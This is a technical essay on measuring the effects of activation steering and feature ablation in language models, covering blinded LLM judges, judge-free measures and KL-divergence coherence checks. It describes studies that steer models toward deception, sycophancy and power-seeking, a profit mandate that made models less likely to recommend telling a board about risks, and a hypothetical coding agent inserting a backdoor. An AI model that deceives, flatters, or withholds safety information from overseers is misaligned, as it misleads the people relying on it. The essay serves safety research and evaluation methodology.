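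The paper describes the judges' rubrics but not their full prompts, so it is unclear whether the prompts included the mandate itself. If they didn't, the original scoring was already blind to the label, and the second round tested only whether the trace had affected the scores. The result is good evidence that it hadn't. A judge that reacts to talk of profit in the rationale could still have produced some of the effect in both rounds.

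Two other results make that less likely to be the whole explanation. The output format has a true-or-false field for whether the board should be told, which can be counted without a judge. Recommendations to tell the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5% under the main treatment. On the document about near-misses in a factory, they fell by 10.5 points while the permissive share rose by only 1.0 point, so the judged measure changed less than the models' own recommendations.

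In a follow-up with four of the models, So removed the warning about needless escalation and varied only the objective. A bare profit objective raised the permissive share by 8.3 points (p = 0.011), while a safety objective of similar force raised it by 0.6 points (p = 0.93). The safety objective worked somewhat like the placebo labels in the previous section, since it showed that adding an objective doesn't by itself make the scores more permissive.

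A stricter blind re-scoring would also mask references to profit in the written fields of both arms. Outsiders can't do this with the public dataset because it omits the raw outputs and reasoning traces.

### A judge that had seen the human average

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, the judges' prompt contained a more direct hint. Nine models that accept images described short silent animations of two triangles. In some clips one triangle coaxes or mocks the other, in some it chases the other, and in some both drift at random. Three LLM judges scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5, and how well the description fitted the clip, from 0 to 3.

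The researchers compared these scores with published averages for people. On the clips with social interaction, typically developing adults averaged 4.3 for intention and a group of autistic adults averaged 2.9. The nine models averaged below both groups, although four scored slightly above the autistic adults' average.

Besides the rubric, the judges saw the type of clip, a one-sentence script of what happens in it, and an expected score range taken from the human average (for example, 4 to 5 for intention in a social clip). The human raters in the original psychology studies also knew the script, but they did not have the expected range. The researchers found the range in their judge prompt only during an audit. It made the comparison partly circular, because the result was how far the models' scores were from the human average, and the judges saw a range based on that average while scoring.

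The researchers re-scored the unchanged descriptions with the same judges and rubric, removing only the expected range. They did this for two versions of the experiment. The models had seen each clip as a grid of 16 frames, which were numbered in one version and unnumbered in the other.

| Social clips | With the human average | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean intention, numbered frames | 2.46 | 2.31 |
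| Mean intention, unnumbered frames | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| Distance from typically developing adults, numbered frames | 1.98 | 2.13 |
| Distance from autistic adults, numbered frames | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Without the expected range, the gap in intention scores between the models and typically developing adults grew from 1.84 to 1.99 points. The range had apparently pulled the models' scores up towards the human average, which worked against the paper's main finding. The nearest human group, based on distances that combine both scores, stayed the same for every type of clip. The change in scores is unlikely to be due to chance, because the judges ran at temperature 0 and had given identical scores in five repeats of a test with 14 reference descriptions, but the paper reports no interval for it.

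The wording of the judge prompt affects this design more than it affects a comparison of two arms. If a new prompt lowers every judge score by 0.1, the difference between two arms stays the same. Here the human averages are fixed, so the result changes by the full 0.1.

The re-score also left the clip type and the script in the prompt. A judge might give the same sentence a higher intention score if the clip is labelled social rather than random, which would bias any comparison between clip types. After the re-score, the number of models whose intention scores ranked the three types in the expected order rose from four to five of nine with numbered frames, and fell from one to none without numbers. Nobody knows how these counts would change if the clip type were hidden too.

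The judge needs the script to know what a clip shows, and so whether a description fits it. Scoring intention seems to need only the description. A further re-score could therefore ask for intention first, with no information about the clip, and show the script only when asking whether the description fits.

The researchers list what they hid from whom instead of calling their design "double-blind". This is better practice than in some clinical research. In *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026), all 18 studies with assessor-rated outcomes reported blinding the assessors, but five didn't say how they kept them blinded.

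### Asking the judge to guess the condition

After the labels are removed, the text can still reveal the condition through a phrase from the system prompt, an unusual length or the repetitive text of an oversteered model. One way to check is to show the judge each stripped output with a description of the two conditions, in a separate call after the scoring, and ask it to guess which condition the output came from. With 100 outputs per arm, random guessing gets 50% right on average, and more than about 57% would be unlikely by chance.

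Clinical researchers have used the same test. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a pilot trial in which assessors guessed each participant's group. Their guesses were significantly associated with the actual allocation, possibly because participants had said things that revealed their group.

A judge can also beat chance for a harmless reason. If steering really does reduce sycophancy, then less sycophantic outputs are more likely to be steered ones. With equal arms and a yes-or-no score, guessing from that score alone is right in a share of cases equal to

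$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\text{effect}|}{2}$$

In the invented example, the blind judge's effect was 18 points, so this comes to 59%, which is above the 57% threshold even if the text contains no other clue. The profit mandate's 6.8-point effect gives only 53.4%, so a judge that identified 80% of those outputs correctly would have to be using other clues.

The test is more informative when it compares outputs that received the same score. If the judge can still separate the arms among outputs it marked as not sycophantic, the text contains other cues. This doesn't prove that the cues affected the scores, but it gives the team a reason to look for them and mask them in both arms. If the judge can't separate the arms, cues may still have affected the scores, since judges in the previous section shifted their verdicts in response to labels they almost never mentioned. Neither of the two studies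 above reports such a test.

### Withholding a label and withholding evidence

A team can also remove so much information that the judge misses real errors. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave the same judges the same text with and without the source document it was supposed to be faithful to. (They call a judge without the source "blind", which differs from how the word is used here.) In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the retrieved passages didn't contain an answer. A judge that couldn't see the passages found nothing wrong with that reply in three attempts. When the same judge was given the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price range.

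On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is chance. Using a more capable judge didn't make up for the missing document. Claude Opus 4.8 without the document did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash with it.

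On news summaries, the main effect of removing the article was that the judge flagged more correct sentences as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 80% of correct sentences without the article and 31% with it. It also found slightly fewer of the real errors when it had the article. A small model matched the errors the judge reported to the errors people had marked, so the news figures are less reliable than the figures for the 1,100 claims.

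Losing this much accuracy can make a real effect almost disappear. A judge that is equally accurate in both arms multiplies the true effect by Schultzberg's factor, $Se + Sp - 1$, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. A true effect of 20 points therefore appears as about 11 points at a balanced accuracy of 0.78, and as about 3 at 0.58. A team that removed the source document together with the label would see most of its measured effect disappear, and could easily conclude that the label had caused the effect.

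One way to sort the fields is to ask whether the judge would need each one if every output came from the same arm. It would need the source document to check a claim and the user's question to recognise flattery, but not the name of the arm. If a field is hard to classify, the team can restore it without the arm label and score the outputs again. It can also compare the judge's accuracy before and after the removal on a human-labelled sample. Removing a field that only identifies the arm shouldn't make the judge less accurate, but removing evidence probably will, in both arms.

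The effect of giving the judge a reference answer depends on the task. When Kumar and colleagues placed a correct reference summary beside the news article, the judge flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%. They think this happened because an article has many acceptable summaries, and the judge objected to sentences that the reference didn't cover. For questions with a single right answer, adding the reference improved balanced accuracy by about 0.05.

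Sometimes one document contains both the evidence and a clue to the condition. Replacing it with an unrelated document of the same length keeps the prompt's format but can mislead the judge, which made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer with a wrong source, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. Showing only the relevant passages works better. When the judge saw just the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as with the full text. Its false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, above the limit the researchers had set in advance.

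## Steering measured with a judge and without one

Blind re-scoring removes labels, but the result still depends on how a judge scores the text. A judge-free measure avoids that dependence but may measure something other than the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured the same steered model both ways. The two measures clearly agreed on only one of the six test sets that had both.

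### Asking the steered model a yes-or-no question

Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards three behaviours: deception, sycophancy and treating a situation as high-stakes. They computed the steering directions from examples with and without each behaviour. The two examples in a deception pair contain the same unfinished true statement and differ only in the system prompt, which calls the assistant honest in one and deceptive in the other. They scaled each direction so that a strength of +1 moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it, and tested strengths of −2, −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5, +1 and +2.

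Their judge-free measure is the normalised indirect effect (NIE). The model reads a short dialogue and then a question, such as whether the assistant in the dialogue was being deceptive. Two worked examples come first, to show the format. The model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the researchers take the probabilities it gives to YES and NO as the next token and subtract:

$$PD = P(\text{YES}) - P(\text{NO})$$

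They average this over dialogues without the behaviour ($PD^-$), dialogues with the behaviour ($PD^+$), and dialogues without the behaviour while steering is on ($PD^-_*$). Then

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

The NIE is 0 if steering changed nothing, and 1 if it makes the model answer the question about honest dialogues as it normally would about deceptive ones. Suppose $PD$ is −0.8 for honest dialogues, 0.2 for deceptive ones, and −0.3 for honest ones under steering. The NIE is then (−0.3 + 0.8) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

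The denominator makes NIE values hard to compare between test sets. If the unsteered model barely distinguishes the two kinds of dialogue, the denominator is small and a modest shift in probability produces a large NIE. On one high-stakes test set the NIE ran from −4.30 to +1.57, a range of 5.87. Since $PD$ lies between −1 and 1, the denominator there was at most 2/5.87, or 0.34.

NIE needs no second model as a grader, but it still relies on a judgement, because it records the steered model's own verdict on whether a dialogue written by someone else is deceptive. A model could start labelling honest dialogues as deceptive without becoming more deceptive itself.

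To measure what the model does, Bajwa and Poesio removed the last reply from each dialogue and had the steered model write a new one. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each new reply two scores from 1 to 10, one for the behaviour and one for coherence. The judge's input contained the scoring instructions, the prompt and the reply, but not the steering strength, so a label revealing that strength can't explain the results below.

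### Where the curves agree and where they part

The table gives results for the difference-of-means direction (the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it). Each cell lists the values at strengths 0, +1 and +2. "Familiar" test sets come from the same source as the training examples.

| Test set | NIE | Judged behaviour | Judged coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, familiar | 0 / 1.54 / 1.57 | 4.08 / 5.88 / 7.54 | 4.17 / 5.21 / 3.42 |
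| High-stakes, real conversations | 0 / 0.72 / 1.34 | 1.67 / 1.92 / 2.38 | 6.21 / 5.79 / 3.92 |
| Deception, familiar | 0 / 0.30 / 1.53 | not scored | not scored |
| Deception, AI Liar | 0 / 0.00 / 0.05 | 2.12 / 2.00 / 2.92 | 5.08 / 8.71 / 7.04 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0 / 0.13 / 0.35 | 6.71 / 7.12 / 6.71 | 6.25 / 6.83 / 4.12 |
| Sycophancy, familiar | 0 / −0.53 / 0.68 | 1.08 / 9.71 / 1.00 | 8.58 / 2.88 / 1.00 |
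| Sycophancy, mathematics | 0 / −0.92 / 0.40 | 1.04 / 9.42 / 1.00 | 8.17 / 4.17 / 1.00 |

The two measures agreed on the familiar high-stakes prompts, where both rose at every step from −2 to +2. The NIE had reached 1.32 by strength +0.5 and could hardly rise further, probably because a probability can't exceed 1, but the judged score kept climbing, from 5.33 to 7.54. The agreement depended on the steering direction. With one taken from a logistic-regression classifier, a strength of −2 lowered the NIE to −3.60 but left the judged score almost unchanged at 4.04.

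On real conversations, steering made the model much more likely to call low-stakes ones high-stakes, but its own replies to them stayed casual.

The familiar deception set has no judged scores, because its prompts become identical once the reply is removed and the model would have written the same text every time. On AI Liar, a set where the same answer is true in one context and a lie in another, neither measure changed much. The largest judged change came from the logistic-regression direction at strength +2, which raised the deception score from 2.12 to 3.54, while the NIE fell to −0.09.

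The Roleplaying set gives the model a reason to lie, such as a student's need for an extension after missing a deadline. Honest and deceptive examples share the same scenario, so removing the reply leaves a prompt that invites deception, and the unsteered model already scored 6.71. The NIE started from honest dialogues, so it had more room to rise. The highest judged score on this set, 7.96, came at strength −2, which steered away from deception, and coherence there was 2.96. Damaged text can therefore raise a judge's score.

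Many of the smaller changes may be noise, since each judged value is the average score of only 24 replies. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.9 points.

The spike in sycophancy is much too large for that. In these tests a professor states a belief, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and asks what the model believes. At strength +1 the judged score rose from about 1 to more than 9 on both test sets. The coherence scores suggest damage, and the NIE fell below zero. A researcher with only the judge's behaviour scores would miss both signs and could report a major success. Even so, the judge may have scored sycophancy correctly, because an incoherent reply can still repeat the professor's wrong number.

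At strength +2, the sycophancy score was back to 1.00 and coherence was also 1.00, the lowest possible value for both. The NIE on the familiar set was +0.68, its highest value for this direction. Someone who relied on the NIE alone would have picked this setting, even though the model can't write a usable sentence there.

Sycophancy also provides the clearest case of the measures disagreeing when steering has done no obvious damage. Bajwa and Poesio tried a third direction, taken from a classifier that learns which tokens to focus on. On the familiar set at strength +2, it gave an NIE of +0.81 and a judged sycophancy of only 1.17, with coherence at 7.96, close to the unsteered 8.58. The steered model was more likely to call other assistants' replies sycophantic, but its own replies remained candid.

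Bajwa and Poesio conclude that the right measure depends on whether the goal is to monitor how the model perceives a dialogue or to change what it writes. Their comparison slightly favours the NIE, because they chose which layers to steer by maximising the NIE on training examples. They didn't check the judge against human ratings. The judge also gave the behaviour and coherence scores in one response, so the behaviour score may have affected the coherence score. It gave unsteered replies an average coherence of 4.17 on the familiar high-stakes set, so a fixed cutoff of 5 would have rejected the baseline.

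### Two measures for two sets of behaviours

When researchers measure some behaviours with a judge and others without one, they can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the behaviour or from the measure. Raval, Song and colleagues ran into this problem in *Curveball Steering* (2026) when they compared ordinary (linear) steering with a curved alternative. Linear steering adds the same direction to every activation. Curveball steering maps the activation into a 20-dimensional space, adds a direction there, and maps the result back. The mapping is nonlinear, so the change depends on the original activation.

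For four behaviours, Raval and colleagues used questions with two options, A and B, and measured how much steering raised the probability of the option that matches the behaviour. For four tone traits, they had a judge score free text from 0 to 100 and reported the increase in the score.

| Behaviour or trait | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B: linear | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: linear |
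|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rise in choice probability (points)* | | | | |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| *Rise in judge score (out of 100)* | | | | |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

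Curveball steering beat linear steering in seven of the eight choice comparisons, but in only three of the eight judged ones, with one tie. The abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering is therefore supported mostly by the choice questions. Raval and colleagues suggest that the tone traits may have a different geometry inside the model. The difference could equally come from the measures, if Curveball steering is better at changing a choice between two letters than at changing prose. Asking A-or-B questions about humour and having a judge score free text for power-seeking would distinguish between these explanations.

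A rise in the choice results may only mean that steering damaged the model. The matching option is sometimes A and sometimes B, so a damaged model that picks letters at random will choose it about half the time. If the unsteered model chose the wealth-seeking option 22% of the time, random choice alone would produce a rise of 28 points. Random choice couldn't produce the 93.4-point rise in corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown), because that requires a final probability of at least 93.4%.

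### Kinds of judge-free measure

| Measure | What researchers record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer log-probability | How likely the model is to give a particular answer | What the model would write if nobody offered it that answer |
| Exact match | Whether the output contains a known string | The same answer in other words |
| Word count | How often certain words or marks appear | The same behaviour expressed with other words |
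| Task result | Whether a test passed or an action happened | Why it did or didn't |
| Activation classifier | Whether the model's activations resemble those from examples of the behaviour | Whether the behaviour appears in the text |

A **log-probability** is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. Researchers often use the difference between two log-probabilities, such as those of True and False. These measures can detect changes too small to alter the output, which makes them useful but easy to overinterpret. If steering raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.1% to 1%, its log-probability rises by 2.3 nats, but the model gives some other answer 99% of the time.

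A forced choice may also reveal little about free text. The model might never raise the subject unprompted, or might choose neither option if allowed. It can even keep choosing sensibly when its prose is incoherent. Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores barely dropped at steering strengths that had this effect. One simple check is to add up the probabilities of the offered options. If the total falls under steering, probability has shifted to outputs that aren't among those options.

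Exact match would suit the mathematics questions in Bajwa and Poesio's study, because each has one correct number and one wrong number that the professor believes. A program could count replies that give only the professor's number, only the correct number, or neither. The "neither" count would include broken replies, which the judge has to place somewhere on a sycophancy scale. Replies that mention both numbers need more care, since "you said 5, but the answer is 6" is a correction.

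**Word counts** work best for behaviours with obvious surface signs. The excited replies in Raval and colleagues' training data are full of capital letters and exclamation marks, so counting exclamation marks would track that trait fairly well. But the count would miss calmly expressed enthusiasm, and a broken model that repeated exclamation marks endlessly would score highest.

**Task results** are closest to what people usually care about. One example is the true-or-false field for telling the board in So's study of profit mandates. But a model can fail a task because it is unwilling or because it is unable, and the result alone doesn't show which. If a steered coding agent stops inserting a backdoor, researchers need to know whether it can still write harmless code of similar difficulty.

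**Activation classifiers** are the easiest to fool, because steering changes the very activations that they read. A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from the activation $h$. If researchers add a direction $f$ at strength $\alpha$ and run the classifier at the same layer, the score becomes

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha f) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha\,(w \cdot f)$$

The last term raises the score whenever $w$ and $f$ point in similar directions, even if the model's text stays the same. Raval and colleagues ran their classifiers at the last layer, after the steered layer, and found that the results resembled the judge's. The model does some processing between those two layers, but each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it, so part of the added direction can remain at the last layer.

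A classifier can also miss a real steering effect. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) compared classifier directions with difference-of-means steering directions for the same four values. The cosine similarity between them was only 0.01 to 0.09, so $w \cdot f$ was close to zero. Such a classifier's score would barely change under steering at that layer, even if the steering changed the text.

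Researchers can avoid measuring their own intervention by storing the steered text, running it through the unsteered model, and classifying the activations from that run. The steering direction is then absent, so only the text can affect the score. The classifier must also have learned the right behaviour. Raval and colleagues asked for short, impersonal text in the neutral training replies and elaborate text in the others, so their classifiers may partly detect length. High accuracy on familiar examples doesn't show that a classifier has learned the right behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio measured accuracy as the chance that a classifier scores a random example with the behaviour above a random example without it. For deception, three of their five classifiers reached 1.000 on familiar data, but the best result on Roleplaying was 0.706, where guessing gives 0.5.

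### Why a second judge is not a judge-free measure

A second judge reads the same text as the first and may make the same mistakes. If both treat fragments as honest, or both prefer a confident tone, their agreement lends support to a wrong score. A second judge can show that a result doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but both scores still depend on how language models react to the text.

Pan and colleagues' main experiment shows how much agreement can vary with the level at which researchers measure it. They steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to emphasise one of four values in its answers to climate questions: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or the interests of future generations. The steering directions for these values overlap, so steering towards one also steers towards the others. Their main method corrects for this. For each question, a judge compared a steered answer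 with an unsteered one and decided which emphasised a given value more.

The outcome is the share of comparisons that the steered answer won on the intended value, minus its average share on the other three values. In the main results, with DeepSeek-Chat as the judge, the corrected method scored +14.0% and the uncorrected one +5.9%. This subtraction is a useful safeguard even with a single judge, because it removes a general preference for the steered text. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the steered answers won 65.0% of comparisons on the intended value but also 57.8% on the others, so much of the apparent success came from that general preference.

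When GPT-4o judged the comparisons again, the two judges' results for the main method were almost identical, at +15.25% and +15.42%. On individual comparisons they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.393. If there were only two possible verdicts and both were equally common, that kappa would correspond to agreeing about 70% of the time. (Judges can disagree about coherence too, so adding a coherence score doesn't avoid the problem.)

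The averages can be close despite this much disagreement because individual mistakes in opposite directions cancel over hundreds of comparisons. Shared mistakes move both averages in the same direction, leaving them just as close together. Pan and colleagues found only weak correlations (below 0.28) between an answer's length and its scores, so length is unlikely to explain their result. They acknowledge that LLM judges may share other biases.

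Chen and colleagues make a more general argument, which separates a judge's *invariance* (the chance that its verdict stays the same when an edit shouldn't matter) from its *sensitivity* (the chance that its verdict changes when an edit should matter). They prove that neither limits the other. For example, a judge that returns the same verdict for every input has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, and two copies of it would always agree. They therefore see no reason to expect that combining several judges would increase sensitivity, even if it increased consistency. This is a prediction from their definitions, and it could fail for judges that miss different edits.

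Their measurements suggest that judges share some blind spots. The seven judges of edited scientific claims came from seven developers and were mostly small models. Each was better at noticing when an edit broadened a claim than when it made the claim more certain, although for one judge the gap was negligible. On average, the judges changed their verdict after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but after only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". If steering made a model drop its hedges, a panel of these judges would probably agree that little had changed.

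Agreement with people is better evidence, but it can also come from surface features of the answers. Chen and colleagues trained a simple predictor on features such as length, punctuation and formatting, and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. It used no measure of whether the answers were correct, yet it matched 67.4% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing.

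## Ablating truth-probe features and checking KL divergence

A judge-free measure still needs a coherence check. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed features from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and counted how often its answer switched between True and False, which requires no judge. They also checked that the model still gave valid answers and that its output probabilities hadn't moved far, but these two checks would miss several kinds of damage.

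### The probe, the features and the three ablated sets

The model was instructed to answer incorrectly, then replied True or False to statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar facts. The probe is a single direction $w$ in the activations of layer 20. Projecting activations onto $w$ separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore encode whether a statement is true even when the model is told to lie. The study tests whether the model uses this information.

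To find out, Tiwari and colleagues split the activation into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary (16,384 features here). Feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$ that depends on the input, so $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$. They ranked the features by $|w \cdot d_i|$, which is how strongly the probe's score depends on each one. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in $f_i$ would move the margin

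$$M = \text{logit(True)} - \text{logit(False)}$$

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. When $M$ is positive, True is more likely than False, and at $M = 2.28$ True is about 9.8 times as likely. The two rankings had little in common, though more than expected by chance. Their top 16 shared 2 features (0.02 expected) and their top 200 shared 22 (2.4 expected).

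Tiwari and colleagues then ablated three sets of equal size:

- **Shared:** features near the top of both rankings.
- **Probe-only:** the features most aligned with the probe, leaving out the shared ones.
- **Random:** features drawn from the rest of the dictionary.

Ablating a set of features means subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation for each feature $i$ in the set, then running the rest of the forward pass. An answer counts as flipped if the sign of $M$ changes.

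| Share of answers flipped | Shared | Probe-only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 13.0% (16 features) to 26.9% (54) | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Average over five resamples | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Ranked on half the data, ablated on the other half | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on $M$, the margin that defines a flip. In that row, the shared set's lead over the probe-only set shrinks to 3.7 points. With 800 statements in each half, the standard error of that difference would be roughly 1.5 points, so the lead is probably real but could be quite small.

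### 86 of 90 flips went from True to False

Tiwari and colleagues give a full breakdown for one run, with 800 statements and 16 shared features. Ablation flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from True to False. Factual accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 flips replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and about 16 did the opposite. On balance, the ablation made the model follow the instruction to answer incorrectly more often, so it did not restore honesty.

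Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the effect as control over the output. They also treat the consistent direction of the flips, 86 from True to False and 4 from False to True, as a sign that the features are causal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the unmodified model had answered True to 710 of the 800 statements. If ablation had flipped 90 answers at random, about 80 would still have gone from True to False. Ablation flipped 12.1% of the True answers and 4.4% of the False ones.

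A better sign of a shift towards False is the average margin, which fell from 2.28 to 0.10 when they ablated the top 96 shared features. (They label this the probe's margin but interpret it as the model's confidence in its answers, so it is presumably $M$.)

They explain the shift by proposing that the shared features carry the probe's truth signal, so removing them takes away evidence for True. The probe's readings don't fit this very well. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 12.1% of answers in a five-seed test but moved the probe's reading by only 5%. Ablating the 16 features best aligned with the probe flipped 6.1% and moved the reading by 16%. A feature that just promotes the word "True" would also strongly influence $M$, and removing it would push answers towards False whatever the statement. Rewording the task so that "True" is the right reply to a false statement could help separate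 these explanations, by showing whether the flips still go towards the word "False".

Either way, the finding holds that a feature's alignment with a probe is a poor predictor of how much it affects the answer. Supporting a claim that these features control honesty would require the reworded test.

### What a valid-answer check can miss

Tiwari and colleagues define coherence as the share of responses that are a valid True or False, and interpret an effect only if coherence stays high. It stayed at 100% in every set. The check matters because $M$ has a sign even when the model's most likely next token is a comma, so without the check, a "flip" could be a switch between two answers the model would never have given.

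They also take the average size of the margin, which stayed between 1.7 and 2.8, as evidence of confident, well-formed answers. This evidence is weak because a margin of 2 means only that True is about 7.4 times as likely as False, whether their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 or 0.0088 and 0.0012.

The larger problem is that each response is one token long. A model that picked True or False at random, or always answered False, would score 100% on this check. The check also can't detect damage to free text, because the model never writes any. The MMLU scores of Izawa and colleagues' steered models had the same limitation.

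Ablating 16 random features is a weak control. Only a small fraction of a sparse autoencoder's features are active on any one input, so this probably subtracts almost nothing. The 16 features best aligned with the probe make a more useful control. Ablating them removed 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared set, but flipped half as many answers. The number of flips therefore doesn't depend only on how much of the activation is removed. However, ablating the shared set changed the output more (0.11 nats of KL divergence against 0.05), so a control matched on KL divergence would be a stricter test.

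### Were the KL prompts neutral?

Tiwari and colleagues removed the shared features and measured a mean KL divergence of 0.11 nats between the model's next-token distributions before and after (n = 600). They cite this as evidence that the ablation causes a localised shift and not a wholesale disruption. They most likely measured the divergence on the task itself, since they don't mention any neutral prompts and 600 is also the number of True/False statements they used per seed in their other tests.

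If so, the figure includes the effect it is supposed to check. Suppose the unmodified model gives True a probability of 0.9 and False 0.1. To flip that answer, the ablation has to bring True down to 0.5 or below, which costs at least 0.37 nats:

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

If 12% of the answers changed by that much, they would add 0.044 nats to the mean KL divergence, and answers whose probabilities shifted without the answer flipping would add more. On these prompts, ablating a feature set that has no effect gives a low divergence and ablating one that works gives a higher one, so a higher divergence could mean either a change in behaviour or damage to the model.

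A KL divergence of 0.11 is not clearly small. It is just above the 0.1 limit that *From Latents to Wires* applies to ordinary writing requests, although the comparison is loose because the same divergence can mean different things on different text.

### Measuring divergence on the same tokens

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used KL divergence for nearly the opposite purpose. They switched off parts of a model and took a larger divergence as a sign that those parts mattered. Their method works just as well for a coherence gate, because the choice of prompts determines whether the divergence measures collateral damage.

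The unmodified model is the reference. It answers a prompt $q$ with a sequence of $T$ tokens, and both models then compute their next-token probabilities at every position of that same answer. Averaging over the positions gives

$$D(q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(P_t \,\|\, Q_t)$$

where $P_t$ is the unmodified model's distribution and $Q_t$ the changed model's, both conditioned on the prompt and the reference answer up to that point. If each model continued its own text instead, a harmless difference in the first word would put them on different sentences, and every later comparison would be between unrelated positions.

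With the reference's tokens, however, the changed model never has to continue from its own mistakes, so a tendency to fall into loops may not show. A team should therefore also let the changed model write its own replies to the neutral prompts. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) counts such a reply as a loop if it hits the length limit or if its last 3,000 characters compress to less than 10% of their size. It also measures how likely the original model would be to write the changed model's answers, which could catch garbled text that doesn't repeat.

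The order of P and Q also matters. Suppose the changed model matches the original except that, at every position, it gives 1% of its probability to junk tokens that the original would almost never produce. With the original model as P, the divergence is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats, but 87% of the changed model's 200-token replies would contain at least one junk token. By the same arithmetic, a divergence of 0.11 nats allows a junk token about once every ten tokens. With P and Q swapped, the divergence in the 1% case is about 0.08 nats if the original gave junk tokens a total probability of one in a million. Reporting both orders takes little extra computation once the probabilities are available.

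Shortcuts in the calculation can hide the same problem. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of space, so some tools keep only the most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) describes such a method, which cuts the storage for a million tokens from roughly 500 GB to under half a gigabyte. But if the junk is spread thinly over many unlikely tokens, the method discards it before comparing the distributions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, kept the 64 most likely tokens and put all the others into one extra category, which would register the junk. The full-vocabulary divergence was typically only 0.3% larger than this estimate.

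Number formats can also distort small divergences. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that with 16-bit numbers and the default averaging, PyTorch returned anywhere from 0 to 58% of the true value for a lightly compressed model, depending on how many rows it processed at once. A gate will pass everything if rounding reduces the measured divergence to 0, so a few positions are worth checking against a 64-bit calculation.

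### Choosing the prompts

Whether a prompt is neutral depends on the study. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used six kinds of prompt, including grammar correction, simple arithmetic and a dialogue in which one character comforts another. Grammar correction would be reasonably neutral in a study of truthfulness, but arithmetic wouldn't, because its answers are true or false. The comforting dialogue would be a poor choice for a study of sycophancy, because a successful intervention might well change how the model reassures people.

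A prompt set that covers only distant topics could miss damage close to the task. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested fact-edited models on unrelated prompts, some of which shared wording with the edit. The measured leakage of edited answers into these prompts was 0.142 when the wording was similar and 0.072 when it was different.

For the truth-probe study, a useful set might therefore include requests for recipes and emails, and requests to translate the same factual statements or put them in the past tense. The translation and tense requests use the same words as the task but don't require the model to say whether anything is true. The system prompt and chat format should match the main experiment, apart from the instruction to deceive.

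The number of prompts limits what a gate can rule out. If none of 50 neutral prompts produces broken text, the true rate of broken text on such prompts could still be about 6% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).

### Setting the threshold from harmless changes

Published KL thresholds differ widely. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), models with slight added noise kept their normal accuracy while the divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) rejects a steering result only when the divergence at the first position reaches 12. That limit excludes only cases where steering disrupts the output too much for any target answer to survive, so a model could pass it and still be badly damaged.

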